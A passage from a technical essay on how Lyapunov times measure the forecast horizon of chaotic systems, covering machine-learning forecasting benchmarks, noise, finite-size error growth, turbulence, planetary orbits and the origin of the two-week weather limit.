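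Gilpin reports that the best models predicted for 14 ± 2 Lyapunov times on average. For comparison, he says that a 1991 forecasting competition at the Santa Fe Institute aimed for about 1 Lyapunov time, that about 5 was typical before large machine-learning models became common, and that the best recent result for single systems was about 10. The longest forecast he highlights is about 22 Lyapunov times, by N-BEATS on the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on the value some time earlier.

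The figure of 14 Lyapunov times is based on a running average of errors. Gilpin's sMAPE at time t is the mean of all percentage errors up to t, and an appendix defines the prediction time as the latest time at which this mean is below 50. The average prediction time by this definition is 13.9 ± 2.8. An alternative definition based on the first doubling of the accumulated error gives 15 ± 5.3, but it also uses accumulated errors, so comparing the two does not show the effect of accumulation.

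The ranking of the methods depended little on the error measure. Mean absolute error relative to a naive forecast gave nearly the same order as sMAPE. The neural differential equation did slightly better under normalised root-mean-square error, and a method that fits products of past values did slightly better under rank correlation. This agreement supports Gilpin's conclusions about which methods are better, but it cannot show how long any of them stays accurate, because changing the length of every forecast by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged.

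For each method, Gilpin also ranked the systems by difficulty, both by the method's error at a given moment and by its average error. For nearly all methods, the two rankings were most strongly correlated at one Lyapunov time. He suggests that this is long enough for differences between systems to emerge and short enough that errors have not yet saturated. This is a good argument for comparing systems in units of their Lyapunov times, and for including the error at one Lyapunov time in any report.

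Gilpin found that forecast errors correlated only weakly with λ before one Lyapunov time and hardly at all at long range. Gilpin suggests that the models may not yet be good enough for chaos to be what limits them, or that predictability may depend on more than λ. A simpler explanation follows from the horizon formula. Gilpin measures forecast length in Lyapunov times, which already accounts for λ, so after a given number of Lyapunov times an initial error has grown by the same factor in every system. Once errors have saturated, they no longer depend on λ. The lack of a strong correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the models have overcome the usual limits that chaos sets on forecasts.

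### Noise and the limit of one Lyapunov time

Durstewitz and colleagues are much more sceptical of long horizons. The Lorenz runs they plot diverge quickly even with 1% noise, and with 10% noise they consider prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless. They therefore urge great care with any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system for longer than that. They regard a score close to one Lyapunov time as desirable, and attribute scores of several Lyapunov times, including Gilpin's, to models trained and tested on noise-free simulations.

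How far this argument applies depends on the size of the noise. The formula for random disturbances gives the following horizons for a perfect model that starts from the exact state, with a tolerance of 0.5.

| Disturbance per unit of time (share of the standard deviation) | Horizon of a perfect model of the Lorenz system |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2 Lyapunov times |
| 10% | 1.9 Lyapunov times |
| 27% | 1.0 Lyapunov times |
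| 100% | 0.2 Lyapunov times |

The effect of "10% noise" depends on how the noise is defined. If a simulation adds an independent random kick of 10% of a standard deviation at every step of 0.01 time units, the kicks add up to a disturbance of 100% of a standard deviation over one time unit, because the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Prediction then fails well before one Lyapunov time. A kick of 1% per step corresponds to the second row, where a perfect model would last nearly two Lyapunov times.

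One Lyapunov time is therefore the limit for a particular level of noise, and a weakly disturbed system can have a horizon several times as long. The warning is still useful for measured data. A forecast can stay within a tolerance of 0.5 for 10 Lyapunov times only if all errors and disturbances together have no more effect than an initial error of about 0.002% of a standard deviation, and few instruments are that accurate.

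Measurement noise limits forecasts less than noise in the system does, because a forecaster can combine several readings to estimate the starting state more accurately. Nine independent readings would at best cut the error to a third and extend the forecast by 1.1 Lyapunov times. Averaging cannot remove random disturbances to the system after the forecast begins, and Durstewitz and colleagues rightly call this a limit in principle.

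They also recommend caution about any evaluation based on valid prediction time, because the result depends so much on the tolerance ε. For a first-crossing score, this dependence is strong mainly at short horizons. For a running-average score, the choice of ε matters at any horizon, because the tolerance and the late error both affect the factor that multiplies the score.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

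The large networks in Gilpin's benchmark learned each system separately. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) instead trained a single transformer, Panda, on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems. They made these systems by randomly altering the parameters of known ones, coupling them in pairs, and keeping only the combinations that passed several tests for chaos. Panda then forecast about 9,300 new systems, none of them related to the training systems, from 512 observed points of each.

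Panda's median sMAPE, averaged over the forecast so far, was 27.6 at 128 points, 36.7 at 256 and 46.3 at 512. A horizon based on this running average depends strongly on the tolerance. Interpolation puts Panda's median horizon at roughly 150 points for a tolerance of 30, but it is more than 512 points for a tolerance of 50. Raising the tolerance by two thirds therefore more than triples the horizon, whereas it would add only half a Lyapunov time if the score were an instantaneous error that grew exponentially.

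Lai and colleagues give these errors by number of points instead of Lyapunov times. Their trajectories have about 100 points per dominant period. If a period lasts about 1.1 Lyapunov times, as it does on average in Gilpin's collection, 512 points would be between 5 and 6 Lyapunov times. This conversion is rough because coupling two systems changes both the period and the exponent.

Lai and colleagues compared Panda with Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, after training Chronos further on the same chaotic systems. With Chronos's errors averaged over several sampled forecasts, its sMAPE over 512 points was 48.3, against 46.3 for Panda, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.33). Panda's median absolute error was clearly lower, though, at 0.65 against 0.85. Part of that advantage may come from smoothing, since they note that Panda's forecasts eventually flatten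 towards the mean.

In *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, Lim, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler model, FreeFM, that needs no training. Flow matching trains a generative model by having a neural network learn a velocity field that carries random starting points to realistic data. Lim and colleagues showed that, for a finite record of consecutive states, the best possible velocity field has an explicit formula. It is a weighted average of the changes that followed similar past states, plus a correction for the random spread that the method adds. FreeFM computes this average directly from the record.

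FreeFM was tested on the 135 systems in Gilpin's collection, with 20 starting points each and 100 points per Lyapunov time. Each forecast used 312 observed points, about 3 Lyapunov times, and ran for 5 Lyapunov times. FreeFM's average valid prediction time was above 1 Lyapunov time and higher than that of any trained model in the comparison. The paper describes its tolerance as "relatively tight". The shaded bands in its plots extend only 0.3 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the results followed a bell curve, such a band would contain about 24% of them, so the differences between systems and starting points are much larger than the bands suggest.

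A score near 1 is roughly what to expect from a method that relies on similar past states. By the earlier estimate for neighbour methods, the nearest of 312 independent points on an attractor like Lorenz's lies about 6% of the attractor's width away. If the width is about four standard deviations, the initial error is 0.25 standard deviations, which gives a horizon of 0.7 Lyapunov times at a tolerance of 0.5. Averaging over several similar states can lengthen this horizon, but consecutive points are not independent, so they cover the attractor less well than the estimate assumes.

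FreeFM outperformed N-BEATS, which was among the best models in Gilpin's benchmark. The leading models in that benchmark averaged 14 Lyapunov times on the same collection of systems. The two studies used training records of different lengths (about 3 Lyapunov times against 11) and different scoring rules. A method's score can therefore change from the order of 1 to the order of 10 Lyapunov times even if its ability to learn chaotic dynamics stays the same.

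Yao and Jiang (2026), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, also work with short records. Their model, PAC-LLM, receives about one Lyapunov time of data and forecasts several more. It rebuilds the system's state from delayed values, then converts short stretches of the rebuilt state into inputs for a language model whose parameters stay fixed. A second branch learns how the variables influence one another. Yao and Jiang report that PAC-LLM outperformed nine other forecasters on simulated and real data, and their evaluation includes valid prediction time. The input, training data and scoring rule all affect such results, so the ranking within their study is more informative than a comparison of its Lyapunov times with Gilpin's.

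### The accuracy that long horizons imply

Inverting the horizon formula shows how accurate a model must have been to achieve a given score. With a tolerance of 0.5, the effective initial error is 0.5e^(−T), where T is the score in Lyapunov times.

| Score in Lyapunov times | Gilpin's description | Implied initial error (share of the standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | target of the 1991 competition | 0.18 |
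| 5 | typical before large machine-learning models | 0.003 |
| 10 | recent results for single systems | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 14 | average for the best models | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 22 | N-BEATS on Mackey–Glass | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last two rows are hard to accept as reported. Gilpin's records had about 90 points per Lyapunov time, so a horizon of 14 Lyapunov times requires an error of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹ at each step, even if the starting state was exact. The smallest typical one-step error that Gross gives for trained models is 10⁻⁷, about 20 times larger. No network that computes in single precision could reach a horizon of 22, because rounding the starting state to about seven significant digits limits the horizon to about 16 Lyapunov times.

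Noise-free data are a necessary part of the explanation because they make high accuracy possible, but the model still has to learn the system's rule to that accuracy from 1,000 points. A method that fits products of past values could do this on many of Gilpin's systems, whose equations mostly contain such products. A general-purpose network like N-BEATS seems less likely to do so.

The scoring rule explains much more. If a running average reaches 50 after 14 Lyapunov times, the forecast first fails after about 7 if the late sMAPE is 100, and after about 9 if it is 144. The implied initial error is between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the one-step error between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁷, within the range that Gross considers typical. Halving a horizon changes the implied error so much because it replaces the ratio δ/ε with its square root. Horizons of 7 to 9 also fit the results of Schötz and colleagues,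 whose best methods stayed accurate for most of a window of nine Lyapunov times on noise-free Lorenz data.

The longest forecasts probably involve nearly periodic systems as well. Gilpin says that the forecasts lasting more than 20 Lyapunov times come from especially predictable systems. In some chaotic systems, a regular oscillation accounts for most of the motion and chaos adds only a small irregularity. If the irregularity makes up 5% of the variance, a forecast that loses track of it completely has a normalised error of only √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32. The forecast stays within a tolerance of 0.5 until it falls out of step with the oscillation, which can take much longer than the Lyapunov time would suggest. Gilpin describes the Mackey–Glass forecast as keeping track of the phase for about 22 Lyapunov times, so its initial error need not have been as small as 10⁻¹⁰.

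Errors in λ are a less likely cause. Gilpin computed each exponent both from the linearised equations and from the separation of nearby trajectories. He also repeated the calculation with 1,000 long trajectories and with 50,000 short ones, and the results agreed to two significant figures. An error of a few per cent in λ would change a score of 14 by less than one Lyapunov time.

Selection may raise the average of 14 a little. If that average uses the best method for each system, chosen by its score on the single test trajectory, some of those methods were just lucky on that trajectory. For example, if five equally good methods have independent horizons with a standard deviation of 2 Lyapunov times, the best of the five will exceed the true mean by about 2.3 Lyapunov times on average.

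Gilpin's average most plausibly reflects a horizon of 7 to 9 Lyapunov times, with a few much longer ones on nearly periodic systems. This is an estimate from his scoring rule. His code is public, so others could settle this by rescoring the same forecasts by when the normalised error first crosses a threshold.

### What to report with a score

A score in Lyapunov times is comparable with another only if a reader can tell how its authors obtained it. A report should state:

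- the error measure, how it combines the variables, and the data used to compute the normaliser
- the tolerance, and whether it applies to the error at each moment or to a running average
- whether the horizon ends at the first crossing or the last
- the value of λ and its source, together with the horizon in the system's own time units
- the number of starting points, the median and spread of the horizons, and how many forecasts outlasted the test
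- the length and sampling interval of the training data, and the noise in the data, the starting state and the system itself
- how long the reference trajectory is reliable
- whether anyone chose the method or its settings by looking at test scores

In an invented example, a model of the Lorenz system has forecasts that last a median of 6.1 Lyapunov times (6.7 time units, with λ = 0.906) over 200 starting points, and the middle half last between 4.8 and 7.5 Lyapunov times. A forecast lasts until its normalised error first exceeds 0.4, and the data and starting states are free of noise.

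These figures imply an effective initial error of about 0.09% of a standard deviation. If the model moves in steps of 0.01 time units, that corresponds to an error of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per step. The forecasters can measure the one-step error directly, and if it is a hundred times larger, they should recheck the scoring rule, the exponent and the test data before trusting the horizon.

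## Systems whose horizon the Lyapunov time misstates

Working back from a score to an initial error, as in that example, assumes that errors grow at the rate λ all the way from δ to ε. This assumption fails for many systems. In some, growth varies so much from place to place that 1/λ is a poor guide to short forecasts. In others, the growth rate depends on the size of the error. The Lyapunov time can then greatly underestimate the forecast horizon, or lead people to expect that better data will lengthen forecasts when it won't.

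### Regions where every error shrinks

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures growth over one short stretch of a trajectory, such as a forecast covers. If the small error that grows most over a time t grows by a factor M, the exponent is

(1/t) ln M

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent, computed over a time t, depends on the starting state and approaches the Lyapunov exponent λ as t increases. *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability* (Ziehmann, Smith and Kurths, 2000) reports finite-time exponents for the Ikeda map, a two-variable model of light in a ring cavity. Even over 256 steps, the exponents for different starting states spanned more than 0.3 bits per step.

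They also proved that the average of these exponents overestimates λ. The error that grows most in the first half of a stretch usually does not end up pointing in the direction that grows most in the second half. The largest growth over the whole stretch is therefore less than the product of the two halves' maxima, and the average falls towards λ as the stretches get longer. A forecaster who uses this average will make the horizon too short.

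Some finite-time exponents are negative, which means that every small error shrinks for a while. Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999), in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems*, proved that the Lorenz attractor has a whole region where this happens. Suppose a second copy of the system differs from the first by u in X, v in Y and w in Z. Subtract one set of equations from the other, multiply each difference by its own error, and add the three results. This gives the rate at which half the squared distance between the copies changes:

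½ d(u² + v² + w²)/dt = −σu² − v² − bw² + (σ + r − Z)uv + Yuw

The first three terms always reduce the distance, and the last two can have either sign. At Z = σ + r = 38 and Y = 0 the last two vanish, so the distance shrinks whatever the direction of the error. The same is true everywhere inside a tube around that line, where

(Z − 38)²/40 + Y²/107 < 1

The tube crosses the upper part of the attractor, and the system spends 13.4% of its time there. Smith and his co-authors derived the result for infinitely small errors, but it holds for errors of any size in the Lorenz equations because the products of errors cancel.

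The Rössler system has no region where all errors shrink at once, and neither does the Moore–Spiegel system, a three-variable model of ionised gas in a star's atmosphere. On about 1.5% of the Ikeda map's attractor, every small error shrinks at the next step. The Hénon map has no region where all small errors shrink in one step, but Ziehmann and her co-authors found a region where they all shrink over two steps.

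Smith and colleagues also followed 512 states of the Lorenz system that an instrument with six-bit precision could not distinguish. A single forecast from such data would fail after two or three Lyapunov times. The 512 states spread out, then drew together again as they passed through the calmer part of the attractor. Their distribution still differed detectably from climatology after 12 time units, or 11 Lyapunov times.

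The paper concludes that positive Lyapunov exponents "place no finite limits on prediction per se", since an infinitely small error never grows large enough to spoil a forecast, and λ does not exactly describe the growth of a finite one. This is correct but narrow, because any real forecast starts with a finite error and so has a finite horizon. In the Lorenz system, 1/λ gives a fair estimate of that horizon because the linearised equations stay accurate until errors are nearly as large as the attractor. Partly for this reason, the paper calls the Lorenz system a "weak straw-man" for evaluating forecast schemes.

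Smith and his co-authors compared the doubling times of infinitely small errors with those of ensembles that started within about 1% of the attractor's width. The two were less closely correlated for the Moore–Spiegel system (0.41) than for the Lorenz system (0.77).

### Doubling times and the choice of starting points

If errors grew at the same rate everywhere, they would double in ln 2/λ and quadruple in twice that time. Smith and his co-authors measured both times for infinitely small errors from starting points spread over each attractor.

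| System | ln 2/λ | Mean doubling time | Median doubling time | 2 ln 2/λ | Mean quadrupling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Moore–Spiegel | 4.17 | 1.22 | 0.24 | 8.34 | 2.18 |
| Rössler | 7.75 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 15.5 | 8.33 |

The mean doubling time is longer than ln 2/λ for the Lorenz system and shorter for the other two. Both differences arise because the inverse of an average rate is not the average time. Suppose errors double ten times in one time unit, then stay constant for nine, and that this cycle repeats. There are ten doublings every ten units, so ln 2/λ is 1. But a forecast that starts at a random moment has a 90% chance of starting in the quiet period, and its error then cannot double until that period ends. Averaged over all starting times, the error takes 4.2 units to double.

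The average would be exactly 1 if each experiment started when the previous error had doubled, because nine of the doublings would take 0.1 units each and the tenth would take 9.1. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, describe this procedure, in which the observer measures the state again whenever the error reaches the tolerance. They show that the average time between measurements is (1/λ) ln(ε/δ), so the horizon formula is exact, as an average, for such an observer. Benchmarks normally use starting points spread evenly over the attractor, and their averages need not agree with the formula.

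In the Lorenz system, an error that enters the shrinking region before it has doubled cannot double until it leaves. The system's mean doubling time is 0.23 time units longer than the formula gives, and its mean quadrupling time is 0.22 shorter. These differences matter little for a score of 10 Lyapunov times, but they are a fifth of a score of 1. In the Moore–Spiegel system, a small error takes a mean of 0.36 Lyapunov times to quadruple, whereas the formula gives 1.39. Averaging a short-range score over thousands of starting points removes the scatter between forecasts but not this offset. Differences in the offset between systems may help explain why Gilpin found so little correlation between error and λ.

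Evaluators can avoid adding further bias by starting forecasts at evenly spaced times along one long trajectory and using the same starting points for every model. If each test begins where the last forecast failed, the starting points cluster in particular parts of the attractor. Smith and his co-authors say some published results contain this bias.

Researchers have recently tried to measure predictability at each state directly. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Dynamical Systems*, Dong, Faranda and colleagues (2024) take a state from a long record and find its nearest neighbours, leaving out those close to it in time. They then move the state and its neighbours forward by the forecast range and count how many of the old neighbours are still among the nearest. The index is the fraction that remain, so 40 out of 100 gives 0.4. Computing it requires no equations and no assumption that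 errors grow exponentially, and it is practical for high-dimensional data. They computed it for the Lorenz system at ranges from 0.05 to 2 Lyapunov times. In its basic form the index uses the state's own future, so forecasters can use it to explain after the event why a forecast was hard, but not to know in advance that it will be.

### Fast and slow parts of one system

Uneven growth mostly affects short forecasts, but a mixture of fast and slow motion can make the Lyapunov time wrong at any range. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* (Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, 1998) couples two Lorenz systems, one running ten times as fast as the other. The fast one has stronger heating (r = 45) so that the two do not synchronise. Uncoupled, the fast system has a Lyapunov exponent of 12.17 and the slow one 0.905. The coupling from fast to slow, the direction that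 matters here, is weak, with a strength of 0.01.

The coupled system's largest Lyapunov exponent is 11.5, close to that of its fast part, so its Lyapunov time is 0.087 time units. But the slow part stays predictable for much longer. In 500 pairs of runs that started from almost the same state, the errors in the fast and slow variables both initially grew at the fast rate. After about two time units, the fast variables in the two runs of a pair no longer resembled each other, and their error stopped growing. The slow variables' error was still small, and from then on it grew at close to the slow system's own rate.

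The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ), captures this change of rate. It is the growth rate of errors of size δ, where δ need not be small:

λ(δ) = ln q/T(δ)

Here T(δ) is the average time in which an error grows from δ to qδ, and q is a fixed factor such as 2. Boffetta and his co-authors measure it as follows:

1. Choose a ladder of error sizes, each q times the one below.
2. Start two copies of the system much closer together than the lowest rung, so that the gap has time to turn towards the direction of fastest growth.
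3. Run both copies and record how long the gap takes to climb from each rung to the next.
4. Repeat from many starting states, average the times for each rung, and divide ln q by each average.

The factor q must be small enough that one step does not mix two different scales of motion. As δ goes to zero, λ(δ) approaches the ordinary exponent. The whole curve replaces λ in the horizon formula. While an error grows by a tiny proportion d(ln s) at size s, the time that passes is d(ln s)/λ(s). Adding up these times from δ to ε gives

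T = ∫ d(ln s)/λ(s), from s = δ to s = ε

If λ(s) is constant, this is the familiar (1/λ) ln(ε/δ).

For the slow variables of the coupled system, the error growth rate λ(δ) was about 11.5 for very small errors and dropped to about 0.9 once the error exceeded the coupling strength of 0.01. At these rates, an initial error of one millionth reaches 0.01 after roughly ln(10⁴)/11.5, or 0.8 time units. It then takes another ln(600)/0.905, or 7.1 time units, to reach a tolerance of 6, which is 0.4 standard deviations of the Lorenz system. The total is about 7.9 time units, whereas the ordinary formula with λ = 11.5 gives 1.4.

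The same problem affects forecast scores. A forecast of the slow variables that lasts 7.9 time units scores 90 in units of the whole system's Lyapunov time. A much poorer forecast, with an initial error of 0.01, still scores 81. Both scores are high mainly because the forecast's duration is divided by the time scale of variables that nobody was trying to predict, so neither is a good measure of the forecaster's skill.

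Boffetta and colleagues found the same pattern in Lorenz's 1996 toy model of the atmosphere, using 36 slow variables, each coupled to ten fast ones. The error growth rate λ(δ) is about 9.9 for tiny errors and settles near 0.5 once errors exceed the typical size of the fast variables.

The ordinary exponent is still the right one to use for anyone who needs the fast variables, or whose errors are smaller than the fast motion. A drawback of the finite-size exponent is that its value depends on how the distance between states is measured, whereas λ does not. In the coupled Lorenz systems, for instance, the curve describes only the slow variables. Dong and his co-authors also object that the finite-size exponent describes growth by an exponential rate even where finite errors no longer grow exponentially. This objection matters less for the horizon, which depends only on the measured times between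 rungs.

### Growth that speeds up at small scales

A system with two time scales has two plateaus in its curve of λ(δ). A turbulent fluid has eddies of every size, and the smaller ones turn over faster, so the growth rate can keep rising as the error gets smaller. The simplest description is a power law,

λ(δ) = Aδ^(−β)

with A and β positive. The error then grows at the rate dδ/dt = Aδ^(1−β). Separating the variables gives δ^(β−1) dδ = A dt, and integrating from the initial error to the tolerance gives

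T = (ε^β − δ^β)/(Aβ)

As δ goes to zero, T approaches the finite limit ε^β/(Aβ), so better data cannot extend the forecast beyond that time. In the ordinary formula, ln(ε/δ) grows without limit as δ shrinks, so better data always extend the forecast, though only slowly.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, fitted this law to published error growth in a global weather model and obtained β = 0.63 and A = 0.1 per day, with errors as a share of their saturation value. With the tolerance at saturation, their values give these horizons:

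| Initial error (share of saturation) | Horizon | Gain from the last tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2 days | |
| 1% | 15.0 days | 2.8 days |
| 0.1% | 15.7 days | 0.7 days |
| 0.01% | 15.8 days | 0.2 days |
| zero | 15.9 days | |

With a fixed exponent, every row would add the same 2.3 Lyapunov times.

Lorenz argued for a finite limit to prediction in a 1969 paper on flows with many scales of motion. He proposed that some deterministic fluid systems are observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic ones. In such systems, two states that differ by a small error become as different as two random states within a finite time, and reducing the error does not lengthen that time. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that Lorenz had this result in mind in his 1972 talk on the butterfly effect. His three equations of 1963 cannot produce this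 result because they do not describe how motions of different sizes interact.

A sum over eddies shows why the limit is finite. In three-dimensional turbulence, the speed of an eddy is roughly proportional to the cube root of its size, so the time it takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. An eddy half as large turns over in 63% of the time. Suppose an error takes about one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches them after

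τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ

Infinitely many steps take a finite time because each is shorter than the step at the next larger eddy size. The same scaling gives β. An error that has scrambled all eddies up to a given size is about as large as the speed of the largest ones, whose turnover time is proportional to the square of that speed, so the error's growth rate is proportional to δ⁻². In *Predictability in the large* (1997), Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues obtained this law and supported it with shell models, which are simplified turbulence models that keep a few variables for each range of eddy sizes.

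The argument depends on how energy is spread over the scales. The cube-root rule corresponds to a spectrum in which energy falls as the −5/3 power of the wavenumber (the inverse of eddy size). If energy fell as the −3 power, eddies of all sizes would turn over equally fast, every term in the sum would be τ, and the total would be infinite. Critics have attacked Lorenz's 1969 model on this point. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a −5/3 spectrum. The paper notes that scientists widely accept his theory of limited predictability but are less ready to accept the model behind it.

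Brisch and Kantz built a system that shows the mechanism without fluid equations. They coupled five copies of a simple chaotic model with seven variables. Each copy, or level, is ten times smaller in amplitude and twice as fast as the one above. An error grows at the rate of the fastest level until it saturates there, then at the rate of the next level, and so on. The growth rate halves each time the error becomes ten times larger, which gives β = ln 2/ln 10, or 0.30.

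By a rough estimate from the parameters of the five-level system, an error takes 0.9 time units to grow tenfold at the fastest level and 13.8 at the slowest. It takes 26.8 to pass through all five levels. Adding infinitely many even smaller levels would increase this total by only 0.9.

### The smallest scale

A system with five levels has a fastest level, so its λ is finite and an extremely small error grows exponentially. Real fluids also have a smallest scale, the Kolmogorov length, below which viscosity smooths out the motion and the growth rate stops rising. In principle, better data would then always extend the forecast. Bednář and Kantz (2022), in *Prediction error growth in a more realistic atmospheric toy model*, accept this but argue that the Lyapunov exponent would still be so large that more precise measurements could never make up for it.

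Mathematicians have not settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a finite limit on prediction in the strict sense. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) finds evidence that the atmosphere has one in a weaker sense, for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales where viscosity dominates. It also describes the effect as intermittent, so the limit matters much less on some days. In *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter in Physics Today, three researchers argue that a real butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because molecular dissipation destroys disturbances that small. Their argument does not address errors of a kilometre or more. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) distinguishes the literal butterfly, sensitive dependence and the finite limit, and calls for the size of a disturbance to correspond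 to a definite physical quantity.

Budanur and Kantz (2022), in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, measured how the exponent changes with resolution. They simulated a stirred fluid in a box on grids of different spacing and applied the rescaling method to each. With lengths and times in Kolmogorov units, the exponent followed

λ ≈ 0.18 × (grid spacing)^(−0.32)

and rose towards the value for a fully resolved simulation as the grid became finer. They then assumed that the initial error is proportional to the grid spacing and put both into the horizon formula. A finer grid reduces the initial error but also shortens the Lyapunov time. The two effects balance when the initial error is about 1/23 of the tolerance, and beyond that point a finer grid shortens the forecast.

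This last result probably overstates the loss of predictability. In the calculation, the error grows at the fastest rate until it reaches the tolerance, but errors in the smallest eddies saturate while they are still small. In 1998, Boffetta and his co-authors used the finite-size exponent to resolve the same puzzle of why a detailed atmospheric model seems less predictable than a crude one. When the growth rate falls as the error grows, refining the grid brings smaller and smaller gains but does not make the large-scale forecast worse.

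### Planets and asteroids

The solar system, by contrast, has a short Lyapunov time but is very stable. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner planets. By the horizon formula, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would grow to the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 115 million years. Yet the solar system is about 4.6 billion years old, some 900 Lyapunov times, and the planets are still in orbit.

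The useful horizon depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Most of the error is in a planet's position along its orbit, while the orbit's size and shape change much more slowly. An astronomer may be unable to predict which side of the Sun the Earth will be on and still be confident that it will be at roughly the same distance. Gilpin's longest forecasts probably benefit from the same effect. In 2009, however, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau computed about 2,500 possible futures over 5 billion years, and in about 1% of them Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated.

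Some asteroids have chaotic orbits that stay stable for far longer than their Lyapunov time, a behavior astronomers call stable chaos. In 1992, Andrea Milani and Anna Nobili reported that one of them, 522 Helga, has a Lyapunov time of only about 6,900 years.

Cecconi and colleagues give the example of an asteroid moving among planets, where λ is a poor guide to predictability. If the asteroid is chaotic on a scale of thousands of years and the planets on a scale of millions, the largest exponent of the combined system is the asteroid's. But the asteroid's mass is so small that it makes the planets no harder to predict. As with the coupled Lorenz systems, the fastest part of the system determines λ, even when that part is unimportant.

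The horizon formula can also overestimate the accuracy of short-range forecasts because it includes only exponential error growth. If an astronomer has a planet's orbital period slightly wrong, the predicted position develops an error that grows in proportion to time. For the first few Lyapunov times, this linear error can exceed the exponential error.

### Testing whether 1/λ is a fair unit

The Lyapunov time is a fair unit for a forecast if errors in the variables the user cares about grow at close to the rate λ all the way from δ to ε. Anyone who can simulate the system can check this with paired runs like those used to estimate λ. A few hundred pairs are enough, each starting much closer together than δ, with distances measured the way the forecasts will be scored. The judge then plots the average logarithm of the distance against time and compares the slope between δ and ε with λ.

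The plain average of the errors would rise faster than the average of their logarithms. Smith and his co-authors list four conditions for the slope to equal λ: a perfect model, infinitely small errors that already point in the direction of fastest growth, averages of logarithms, and enough starting points to cover the attractor. A plain average can therefore make a correct λ look wrong.

If the line is straight and its slope is within perhaps 20% of λ, scores in Lyapunov times are reasonable, although scores below about two still depend on the starting points. The Lorenz system meets these conditions well enough for most purposes. If the line bends, the judge should read off the measured curve how long the average pair takes to go from δ to ε. This is the horizon of a perfect model with the same initial error, and the forecast can be scored by the share of it that the forecast lasts. In the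 coupled Lorenz systems, a forecast of the slow variables that starts with an error of one millionth and lasts 4 time units would score 51% of the possible 7.9 time units, which is far more informative than a score of 46 Lyapunov times.

A quicker check is to reduce the initial error tenfold and see how much longer the forecast lasts. If the Lyapunov time sets the horizon, the gain should be 2.3 Lyapunov times at every level of precision. For the slow variables of the coupled system, the gain is about 2.5 time units when the initial error is well above 0.01, but only 0.2 below it. Ding and Li (2013), in *Relationships between the Limit of Predictability and Initial Error*, studied this dependence in a single Lorenz system and a coupled one, and defined the limit as the time when the error reaches 95% of its saturation level. Gains that keep shrinking with every improvement indicate a power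 law, in which case the judge should also estimate the maximum horizon.

When the equations are unknown, the neighbour methods for estimating λ already produce an error growth curve, and its shape is more useful here than its slope. Bednář and Kantz use a simpler method for archived weather forecasts. They average the error at fixed lead times, compute the growth rate from one lead time to the next, and plot that rate against the size of the error. The result differs slightly from the finite-size exponent because it groups errors by time instead of by size, but it matches what a forecaster experiences. The Lyapunov time 1/λ is an adequate horizon if the plot is flat, but not if the growth rate rises steeply as errors get smaller.

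Simulating pairs with a trained model instead of the true equations brings back the circularity described earlier. For example, a model that omits the fast variables will never reproduce the bend.

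## The two-week limit of weather forecasts and the AI models that test it

A single Lyapunov time describes the atmosphere poorly, because small errors grow faster than large ones and forecasters mostly care about the large, slow motions. But meteorologists have long quoted a single limit, about two weeks, for forecasting the weather on a particular day. Since 2023, work with AI weather models has reopened the question of whether that limit is right.

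### Where the two weeks came from

In 1966 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, published a report on whether a worldwide observing system was feasible. To find out how much good data could improve forecasts, the panel used twin experiments, which are paired runs of one model from nearly equal starting states. It relied mainly on a model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at the University of California, Los Angeles. Errors doubled in about five days, and the panel put the limit of forecasting at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

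An error that doubles every five days grows sevenfold in two weeks. By the horizon formula, the panel's limit therefore applies to a tolerance seven times the initial error. At the same growth rate, data ten times as accurate would have added more than 16 days. The two-week limit of 1966 so depended on the quality of the data, and a constant doubling time does not set a maximum forecast range.

The experiments behind it also gave different results. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a review of this early work, quotes one set in which all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere disappeared after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, tiny errors grew slowly for a month because the simulated flow was nearly periodic, then doubled every six or seven days once the flow became irregular. In *Early history of global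 atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado recalls showing Charney the results of a similar pair of runs, in which the error seemed to reach its maximum after about three weeks.

In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to expect a limit when he argued that errors in small motions spread to larger scales in a finite time. He estimated the limit at "perhaps three weeks". He also looked for pairs of past days with similar weather, called natural twins, and measured how fast they diverged. No two days in the record were very close, so he used the growth law he proposed that year to extrapolate to small errors, and got a doubling time of less than three days. The review concludes that the two-week limit resembles Moore's law, an empirical regularity that people came to treat as a law of physics.

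### How fast errors grow in operational forecasts

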